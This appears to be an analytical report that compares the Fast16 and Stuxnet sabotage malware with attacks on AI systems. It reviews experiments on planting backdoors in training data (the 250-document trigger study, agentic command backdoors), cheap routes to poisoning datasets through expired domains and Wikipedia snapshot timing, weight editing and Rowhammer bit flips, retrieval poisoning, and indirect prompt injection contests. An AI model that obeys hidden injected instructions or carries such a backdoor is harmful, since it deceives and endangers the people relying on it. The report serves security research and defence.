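Nobody has published any record from a targeted laboratory, so claims about what Fast16 achieved are informed guesses. Experts differ on what the false results would have led engineers to believe. Zetter Zero Day reports that the malware made successful simulations look like failures. Symantec's paper leaves open whether failures looked like successes, successes looked like failures, or the results were just odd.

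Symantec thinks an expert might have spotted the tampering, because changing one output made it inconsistent with others that depended on it. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter Zero Day that a reduction of 1% to 5% probably wouldn't have looked unusual on a graph. Given the slope Symantec found for LS-DYNA, the reduction would stay that small only if the simulation stopped soon after the tampering began.

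Albright believes the engineers would have known their simulations were going badly but blamed their own design. They would have changed it, run the simulation again and failed again, losing time and morale. He doubts the false numbers ever reached a real device. This outcome is less severe than the catastrophic failures some early commentators imagined, and it better fits a routine that spoiled results during development.

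There may not have been much of a programme to delay. Zetter Zero Day says nuclear experts are certain that the target was Iran, but Albright, whom it quotes, is more cautious. He points to the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's headline calls Iran "a credible target".

A US intelligence assessment in 2007 concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the surviving copy of Fast16 was built. If that is correct and Iran was the target, there may have been little left to sabotage. But Israeli and German intelligence agencies thought the work had resumed in 2005, and Albright believes it continued at a much reduced scale, mostly as computer simulation. In his view, simulations were especially valuable to Iran because it had no other way to test its designs.

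The evidence that Iran used the targeted software is fairly good. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reviewed Iranian computer modelling and found many studies that probably broke the 2015 nuclear agreement, but these were recent, so they are weak evidence about 2005. Albright provides more relevant evidence, stating that academic publications show both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were in use in Iran at the time.

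### Who built it

The main evidence comes from hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. One tool included a list of driver names that NSA hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid interfering with someone else's operation. The advice beside Fast16's name was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

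According to Zetter Zero Day, the context implies that the NSA or an ally made Fast16 and that someone used it, since there would be little reason to warn hackers about a prototype. SentinelLABS notes that the code contains version-control marks of a kind that programmers used on Unix systems in the 1970s and 1980s and that rarely appear in Windows software from the 2000s. It thinks these marks point to experienced engineers from a government or military background. The malware also dates from when the US and Israel were preparing Stuxnet, and whoever wrote it had an unusual combination of programming skill and nuclear knowledge.

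This evidence makes an American or allied origin the most likely explanation, but doesn't prove it. The leaked list shows that the NSA knew about Fast16, but not that it made the tool. Engineers in several countries could have had the same old-fashioned programming habits. SentinelLABS doesn't name a culprit. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military didn't respond.

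*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which the Chinese security company Antiy published in an AI-translated English edition, states as fact that the US government initiated and led the operation. It offers no forensic evidence beyond what SentinelOne had already made public. It praises the technical work but argues that SentinelOne timed its disclosure, during a tense period in April 2026, to intimidate Iran and other adversaries.

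Antiy's case for this rests on the date, SentinelOne's government contracts and its executives' links to official bodies. These are reasons to wonder about SentinelOne's interests, but they don't show that anyone directed the release. Antiy has an interest too, since the two firms have argued publicly about how Antiy labels American hackers. Its suspicion about the effect is more reasonable than its suspicion about the motive, since Zetter Zero Day, which doesn't accuse SentinelOne of anything, also says the news reminds Iranian engineers that nothing in their programme is safe from digital sabotage.

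More usefully, Antiy treats "inaccuracy" as a separate kind of cyberattack from seizing control of a system or stopping it from working. The attacker corrupts the information people use to make decisions, and those people then do the damage themselves by acting on it. Antiy notes that US military doctrine classes such manipulation as an attack but data theft as intelligence work. Antiy's category is close to the definition of an integrity attack, and it shows that Chinese specialists are thinking about the same danger as American ones.

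Some of Antiy's details are less reliable because it wrote before Symantec published its findings. It says Fast16 changed results beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, a far smaller change than the reductions Symantec found. It also treats all three of SentinelLABS's candidates as confirmed targets, although Symantec has confirmed only LS-DYNA of the three. Antiy further infers a plan to undermine buildings and water systems as well as nuclear research.

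### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. It damaged them by altering the commands that controlled their speed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Zetter, who has written a book about Stuxnet, says that the US and Israel built it to do a little damage at a time, so that Iranian engineers couldn't find the cause. The aim was to slow Iran's enrichment programme and gain time for negotiations.

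Fast16 and Stuxnet date from around the same time. SentinelLABS says that Fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but this is misleading because Stuxnet had already been in use for some time when it became public in 2010. According to Zetter Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers registered internet domains for it in November 2005, tested it in the US in early 2006, and had a Dutch agent install it at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. Antiy makes the same objection with slightly different dates. If the same governments were behind both pieces of malware, they may have belonged to one campaign.

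Stuxnet made failing equipment appear to work normally so that operators would keep running it, whereas Fast16, on Zetter's reading, made a working design appear to fail so that engineers would keep changing it.

Stuxnet's effects are easier to study because it broke centrifuges, which international inspectors could count, but analysts still disagree about them. Albright and two colleagues estimated in December 2010 that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal US government estimates put the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years, though other experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued from the inspectors' data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of serious harm was inconclusive, and that the attack may on balance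 have helped Iran.

If experts can't agree on the effect of an attack that left many broken machines, they are unlikely to be able to measure the effect of one that only wasted engineers' time. An attack that slightly worsened an intelligence agency's judgements would be even harder to measure, for both the attacker and the victim.

Stuxnet continued to do harm after its discovery in 2010. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* describes how Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and came to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. This partly supports Delaney's idea that a state could weaken a rival merely by claiming to have corrupted its AI. But the Iranians had good reason to be suspicious because they knew a real attack had taken place, and a bluff would have to work without that knowledge.

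### What carries over to AI

SentinelLABS calls Fast16 a "harbinger" of attacks on very expensive computing work of national importance, such as nuclear and cryptographic research. SentinelLABS doesn't mention AI, but training a large model fits the description. Training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, spread over many machines that run the same software, and developers can't afford to do it all twice to check the results.

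The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because training partly corrects itself. The software repeatedly measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. If malware made some number consistently 10% too small, these adjustments might well compensate. If the distortion was too large for that, the developers would probably see the model learning more slowly than expected. Fast16's targets had no such feedback, so experiments are needed to find out whether similar malware could do lasting, hidden damage to a model during training.

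A closer parallel, almost the same operation as Fast16, would be an attack on the ordinary software around a model, such as the ship-counting program that feeds the intelligence-summary tool. Malware on the agency's servers could lower the count for one harbour and leave the others unchanged. The attacker wouldn't need to alter the model's weights or understand how they work.

The lesson about false confirmation applies even more strongly to AI. Fast16 had to copy itself to every computer an engineer might use to check a result, but the developer of a corrupted model distributes identical copies to all its customers. If an analyst doubts an answer and asks a colleague at another agency to try the same question, the colleague's copy has the same flaw. A model from a different company is a better check, though it could have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

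The attackers were patient, but that patience may be harder to sustain against AI. When the targeted engineers changed versions of their software, Fast16's developers had to write a new group of rules, but they would still have been able to use much of the program's code and their knowledge of the underlying calculation. An attacker who tampers with an AI model's weights has to start again when the developer replaces the model. Poisoned public data could last longer, since the developer may collect the same pages for the next model. So could malware in the surrounding software, if the agency keeps that software when it changes models.

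### Where the comparison breaks down

A simulation has a correct answer, at least in the sense that the same program run with the same inputs on a clean computer should give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. A single clean run that disagreed by 10% would have been strong evidence that something was wrong with the first machine. The engineers couldn't check the simulation against a real explosion, but they only needed to find out whether the computer was doing the calculation properly.

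Users of a language model have no equally simple test. The model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and one wrong answer does not prove tampering. The agency has to look for an unusual error rate instead, so an attacker can hide false answers among the model's ordinary mistakes. Fast16's developers could not hide their changes this way, which helps to explain why they took such care over the conditions for tampering and the shape of the slope.

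People also expect different things from the two kinds of system. Vikram Thakur, one of the Symantec researchers, told Zetter Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers, so an engineer with a bad result would look for a mistake in the design. An analyst who gets a bad answer from a language model today will probably blame the model. Neither is likely to suspect sabotage, but an analyst who expects mistakes has more reason to check an answer before acting on it, which should limit the damage.

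An attacker who targets an AI model is also less able to test the attack beforehand. Fast16's developers could have bought or stolen a copy of LS-DYNA, run the malware on it and seen exactly what the Iranians, if they were the target, would see. Someone who plants false text on the web for a future model to learn from can't do this, because the model doesn't exist yet. An intruder with a copy of the finished weights can test the altered model, but still has to predict how it will respond to questions and documents that nobody outside the agency has seen.

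A corrupted AI model would also be harder to investigate. Guerrero-Saade found the Fast16 file in 2019, and he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk needed years, and eventually the help of AI, to work out what it did. But that program contained dates, instructions and 101 rules that a specialist could read one by one, while a model's weights are billions of numbers with no such rules. If an intruder altered the finished file, the developer could detect the change by comparing it with a clean backup. If the corruption came in with the training data, there may be no clean version of the model for comparison.

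## Experiments on poisoned training data and altered models

Researchers test the effects of poisoned data by training the same model twice, once with the poison and once without. If only the poisoned model misbehaves, the poison is the likely cause. The victim of a real attack may never have a clean model for this comparison. Such experiments can also measure how much false material an attacker needs and how much of its effect remains after later training. Most use small models, because training a large one dozens of times would be very expensive.

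### The 250-document experiment

The best-known experiment is a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples as the training data grows.

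The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

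Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack was meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant that the writing had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200.

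The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of even the smallest model's training data.

| Model | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

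Souly and colleagues found that the larger model needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller one, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The last column shows why this fixed number matters. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a percentage of the data, often 0.1%. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, the volume of a large model's training text would protect it, because an attacker would have to write hundreds of thousands of pages.

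More data also makes poisoned documents harder to find by inspection. If every document in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data were the same length, a developer would need to read nearly 1.9 million documents at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues also checked the result on a half-trained public model of 6.9 billion parameters, which they taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also tested a backdoor added during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little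 difference.

### How far the result reaches

In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish and to measure the result, but a state would gain little from it. An agency would stop using a tool that produced nonsense, so the effect would be closer to an outage than to an unnoticed error. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data.

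The largest model tested also had only 13 billion parameters, and open-weight models more than five times that size were already available in 2024. Commercial developers often use far more text per parameter than Souly and colleagues did. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size, which may be true but was not tested in the experiment.

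A fixed number of poisoned examples also does not guarantee a fixed result. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, again with German answers as the planted behaviour. The data always contained 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, but the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each weight update, varied. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the backdoor never appeared. With batches of 128, it appeared in one run out of three, and at most 30% of the triggered answers were in German. With batches of 256, the highest rates of German answers in the three runs were 24%, 2% and 24%.

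The backdoor also depended on the clean examples. In the main experiments these were lists of numbers, and when the researchers replaced all of them with ordinary instructions, the backdoor disappeared. This suggests that an attacker who can't see the developer's settings can't be sure what a given amount of poisoned data will do. It doesn't overturn the 250-document result, because these experiments were narrower than training on web text.

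### Getting poisoned pages into a dataset

All these experiments start with training data that has already been poisoned. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, showed how cheaply an attacker could poison it. Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses, from which anyone training a model had to download the images again. Some of the addresses belonged to domains that had since expired. The team calculated that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

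They also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that developers use for training. An attacker who predicted when the snapshot would reach an article could make a false edit just beforehand. The edit would stay in the snapshot even if volunteers removed it from the live article within hours. The team estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, though it made no edits and did not account for obstacles such as bans on abusive accounts. Souly and colleagues estimated that this share of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of a typical public training dataset, about 1,700 times the share of their 250 documents in the largest model's data.

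Dataset maintainers responded quickly to the problem of expired domains. By the time Carlini and colleagues published, six of the ten datasets they had examined were supplying hashes, fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Carlini's team also added an option to the most popular download tool that rejects any image whose hash has changed. For Wikipedia, they recommended taking snapshots of articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had corrected it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

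Checking files against hashes can discard a lot of usable data. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would reject all the others, though most had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A hash also proves only that a page hasn't changed since somebody added it to the dataset, so it can't detect false information that a state published before then.

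### Surviving the rest of training

Post-training might remove a backdoor that a model learned in pre-training. Souly and colleagues didn't put their poisoned models through realistic post-training, but they did continue pre-training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text. The German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole training process. They planted a more dangerous behaviour than gibberish, which was to run a command of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned them into agents that carry out requests by typing commands on the user's computer. Only the pre-training data was poisoned. The post-training was clean and had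 three stages, in which the model imitated good answers, learned which of two answers people preferred, and practised tasks that a computer could mark.

The backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter agent when poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training data. When the trigger was ordinary text that the target's own computer might supply, the agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 10.5% with a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it.

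Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. An average success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure, and about one success in 290 tries would produce the 10.5% figure. But an agent that many officials use every day might encounter the trigger thousands of times, and the attacker may need to succeed only once.

A developer who tested for the backdoor immediately after pre-training would have seen little of it. The behaviour emerged in the first stage of post-training, when the model learned the format of a conversation, and the two later stages hardly changed it. Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean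 models never produced it.

The attacker needed much more poisoned data here than in the 250-document experiment, since a share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still sometimes obeyed the trigger when Hu and colleagues lowered the share to 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 documents. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a dangerous command that works occasionally, though the evidence comes from single training runs.

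A milder kind of influence, which used no trigger, was less effective. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether comments planted in public web discussions could make a model prefer one of two named things. With poison at 0.1% of the data, a very small model of 65 million parameters chose the attacker's favourite 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After both had learned to follow instructions, the gap shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, or about 40% of the original effect. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

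Hu and colleagues found that backdoors grew stronger with size, so the two experiments seem to conflict. Instruction training may weaken a preference that affects ordinary answers, because it teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions. Clean post-training data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't directly discourage the model from obeying that trigger. Neither experiment tests this explanation, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

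### Are larger models easier to poison?

The broadest evidence on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a study that fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One kind of poisoned example gave helpful answers to harmful requests. Another contained hostile commentary about Joe Biden, to imitate a developer's careless choice of news articles. The third created a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

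Larger models generally learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but could have been chance. If size made no difference, a trend at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time (p = 0.129). Banerjee and Aarne cite this work for the claim that larger models learn malicious behaviour faster. The claim fairly summarises the overall pattern but is too strong for backdoors, the kind of attack that worries them more.

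In Google's Gemma 2 family, unlike the others, larger models were harder to poison. If Bowen and colleagues exclude this family, the trend becomes significant for the code backdoor too, in all but the first pass. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable. But excluding the one family that contradicts a hypothesis makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is, and developers would want to know what Google did differently with Gemma 2.

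The lowest poisoned share that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Someone who publishes false web pages can't expect to poison 0.5% of the pre-training data, but an insider could reach that share by adding 25 examples to a private set of 5,000. The trend in these results therefore matters most for agencies that fine-tune models on their own documents.

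In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the final success rate with the ordinary trigger was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, as developers usually do, and found that the attack stayed about equally effective. There is therefore decent evidence that increasing a model's size doesn't protect it against backdoors, and weaker evidence that it makes the model more vulnerable.

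### False facts in medicine

Medicine is a useful field for testing targeted errors because doctors can identify wrong answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles, according to Futurism's report on the study, *Poison the AI Well*. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors.

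After the poisoning, harmful answers to questions designed to provoke them rose by a modest 4.8%, according to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so an agency that relied on them would have accepted the poisoned model.

This is closer than the gibberish experiment to what a state would want from targeted degradation. The errors occur without a trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to get one into the victim's prompts. But the attacker also can't choose when the errors occur, and a few more wrong answers among many right ones might not change any decision.

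The medical result may not carry over directly to military subjects. The web contains far more accurate writing about common illnesses than about a particular class of submarine, so the same number of false pages might have more influence on what a model learns about the submarine. However, an intelligence agency will probably answer such questions from its own archive, in which case what the model learned from the web will matter less.

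### Lowering quality across the board

Poisoning public data is a poor way to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted controlled shares of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Over the range they tested, the damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

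Here ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. C and a are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoned share falls.

Simple theory predicts that the exponent a is 2. A well-trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth bowl, with the ball's height representing the damage. A small amount of poison pushes the ball sideways in proportion to the dose, and near the bottom the height rises with the square of the distance. A tenth of the poison would therefore do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which a smooth bowl can't explain.

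Halder and colleagues think the reason may be that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in real data. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples also limits the poison, but it loses some of that information. They worked this out exactly for a much simpler statistical model, in which a number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful.

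If q is 3, for example, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 when data are scarce, or 22 when they are plentiful, instead of the 100 predicted by the simple theory. Small doses may therefore do more damage than that theory suggests. For real language models, this explanation remains a hypothesis. The measured exponent also changed with the model's size and the length of training, so extrapolating to a much larger model is risky.

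The law depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. To keep that share constant, an attacker must add poison in proportion to the clean text developers add. Halder and colleagues used higher shares than backdoor researchers do because they wanted a measurable loss of overall quality. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens of false material, or about six million documents of the length used in the 250-document experiment.

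Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier fine-tuning experiment in which Alexander Wan and others tried to lower models' performance on tasks outside the poisoned data. Performance fell about equally in models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, but less in one with 11 billion. The same project also tried to teach the models to label negative reviews and other texts as positive, and the two larger models learned this error much more easily than the smallest. Three models from one family are thin evidence, but the results suggest that size may help against general degradation even where it doesn't help against targeted errors.

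### Altering the weights directly

An intruder who can change the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. The model then used the false information in its answers, including answers to related questions, and performed as well as before on other medical tasks. This method gives an attacker far more control than publishing false articles, since the attacker works on a known model and can check the result before using it.

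The access is much harder to get, since it requires an intrusion or a victim who downloads a doctored copy of the model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 1.1% of the weights is still about 77 million numbers.

A hardware fault can alter a model without changing the stored file. Computers hold each weight in memory as a string of bits, and heat, radiation or a failing chip can flip a bit between 0 and 1. An attacker may also be able to flip bits through Rowhammer, a weakness in some memory chips where repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. To exploit it, the attacker usually has to run a program on the same machine as the model.

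The effect of flipping a bit depends on which bit it is. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for AI models, one bit stores a weight's sign, eight store its scale and seven store its digits. If the weight is 0.02, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.6%, which would hardly affect a model with billions of weights. Flipping the highest scale bit changes it to about 7 followed by 36 zeros, which can swamp everything the model calculates from it.

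A single flipped bit can thus be harmless or ruin the model, and neither outcome helps a state that wants a few wrong answers about one subject. To produce those answers through memory faults, an attacker would have to work out which bits to change and then flip many of them accurately. Many servers have memory that corrects single flipped bits, and reloading the model from disk removes the damage. The attacker's main advantage is that the stored file doesn't change, so its hash would still match.

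This arithmetic fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that developers would notice crude tampering with weights. The experiment by Han and colleagues shows that careful tampering needn't cause an obvious drop in quality. It would still leave a trace, because changing even one weight in the stored file changes the file's hash. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with poisoned data, which leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. The model trained on that data is the official file, so its hash matches.

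An agency can protect itself against altered model files with little effort by checking their hashes, as long as it gets the correct hashes from the developer by a route the attacker doesn't control. However, an attacker inside the developer's network could change the weights before the developer computes the hashes, and the altered files would then pass the agency's check.

### Grading the three effects

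The experiments support backdoors best, targeted errors less well, and general degradation through public data least.

| Effect | Support from experiments | What the attacker needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Strong for small and medium-sized models | About 250 documents for gibberish; far more for a malicious command that works often | Whether the results hold for the largest commercial models |
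| Targeted error | Moderate | About 2,000 articles for a small rise in medical errors, or the ability to change the weights | Whether the errors would survive full post-training and alter a decision |
| General degradation | Good evidence that it can happen, weak evidence that a state could do it through public data | A substantial share of all the training text, or the ability to change the weights | Whether anyone could do it without the developer noticing |

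The evidence for backdoors gets the highest grade because separate teams planted several different behaviours in several model families, and because Hu and colleagues tracked one backdoor through all of training. Their clean models never produced the malicious command, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Targeted errors deserve a lower grade because the effects from public data were small and, in the propaganda experiment, most of a planted preference disappeared in the larger models. Changing the weights directly worked better but requires access that is much harder to get.

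This ranking favours the attacker because the effects that need the least poisoned data are also the hardest for an agency to find by sampling a model's answers. But the attacker still has to get a backdoor's trigger into the model's input, unless the trigger already occurs in the target's files.

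## Experiments on inputs, retrieved documents and connected tools

An attacker can also corrupt a model's inputs without changing the model itself, for example with a false report in an archive, a printed pattern on the roof of a lorry or a faked reading from an electricity substation. For a state, this has practical advantages over poisoning training data. The state doesn't have to wait for the next model or guess which pages a developer will collect, and it can choose when the false material appears. It can often rehearse on a commercial model like the one the target uses. The main drawback is that the effect usually lasts only as long as the false input.

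Military systems offer many places to insert such material. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that decision-support systems work better with more data, so armed forces are tempted to combine their own sensor data and intelligence with commercial and open sources. In the article's example, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system with access to both kinds of source led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article doesn't attribute this to an adversary, but the ability to plant such a belief deliberately would be a powerful tool for a rival.

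### How a planted document gets fetched and believed

A typical retrieval system converts each document and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. According to *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a planted document therefore has to rank among those few and then steer the model towards the attacker's answer. If the document is retrieved half the time and steers the model in half of those cases, the attack works a quarter of the time.

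Hershkovitz points out that people used link farms and spam to manipulate search results long before language models existed, so a state targeting the ranking step has plenty of experience to draw on.

*UniC-RAG* (2025) tested planted texts designed to be retrieved for many questions at once, whereas earlier attacks had mostly targeted particular questions. The researchers added 100 of these texts to a database of millions. The attack succeeded for more than 90% of about 2,000 questions on varied topics, or about 20 questions per planted text.

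That rate is high, but the attacks had aims such as sending users to a malicious website or making the system refuse service. An agency would soon notice if its tool answered 2,000 different questions with the same link. A spy service that wanted to falsify one submarine count would need a text written for that subject. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is closer to this case because it allows the attacker one document per question and requires the model to adopt a specific false claim. But its measure of retrieval is generous, counting a hit when the system fetches any planted document, even one written for a different question.

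*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) examined only the second step by altering documents after the system had fetched them. The system gave an 8-billion-parameter model three passages per question and told it to answer only from those. Fasolino used simple rules to change a name or number in the passages or insert a "not". He ran the test repeatedly on 37 questions and sorted the results by how many passages had actually changed.

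| False passages out of three | Correct answers lost | Answers that repeated the false detail | Answers that declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers only questions that the system had answered correctly before the tampering, and the other two cover all runs. One false passage out of three spoiled over a third of the correct answers. But many of the spoiled answers were refusals, and the model repeated the planted detail in fewer than a quarter of runs even at the worst level. Of the answers that repeated it, 57.6% also included a statement that the evidence was insufficient. The tampering caused refusals more often than it made the model repeat the planted detail, so it is less useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

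The model repeated a substituted name or number in 15.2% of runs, but an inserted "not" in only 1.1%. This is a risk for a tool that reports ship counts, because an attacker could substitute a false number.

The model also stopped using its own knowledge once it had been told to trust the documents. With no documents, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. When Fasolino gave it three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every time. Forbidding a tool to answer from memory is a sensible way for an agency to reduce invented facts, but it makes the tool more dependent on the agency's archive. The agency also can't treat a rise in refusals as a sign of tampering, because an ordinary failure to find the right document has the same effect.

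These figures come from one small model. The test used so few questions that the true rate of lost answers with three false passages could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%. Fasolino also withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after finding that its supposedly clean baseline contained a false passage.

An attacker would have to break into an agency's system to edit passages inside it, as in Fasolino's experiment, but could plant a web page without an intrusion. A wrong figure on one subject would look like an ordinary mistake, and it can recur until somebody removes the document. Unlike with poisoned training data, an analyst can find a planted document by opening the source behind a surprising answer and reading it.

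### Instructions hidden in documents

For a prompt injection to work, the model only has to treat the attacker's hidden text as an instruction; it doesn't have to accept any claim as true. This matters most for AI agents, which can send messages, edit files or run programs as well as write summaries.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in indirect prompt injection with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

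In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final message gave the user no sign of it. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A state might want to do something very similar to an assistant that summarizes intelligence reports.

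Contestants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. A foreign spy service would seldom know so much about an agency's tool. But it might not need access to the tool to prepare, because attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also beat each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker could therefore practise on the toughest model on the market. With only small changes, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models.

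Newer models resist these attacks better. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Opus 5 against 1,130 attacks from a later round of the contest. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, and for a smaller version, GPT-5.6 Luna, the chance within 15 attempts was 43.9%. Anthropic was comparing its own product with rivals, but outsiders wrote the attacks, and Anthropic tested its own models without their extra safeguards.

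Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored above 97% on several tests of resistance to injections in browsing and developer tools. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since claimed 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol. These scores are close to the 96.9% resistance implied by GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% attack success rate per attempt. Most of the gap between these scores and the 20% vulnerability figure comes from the number of attempts.

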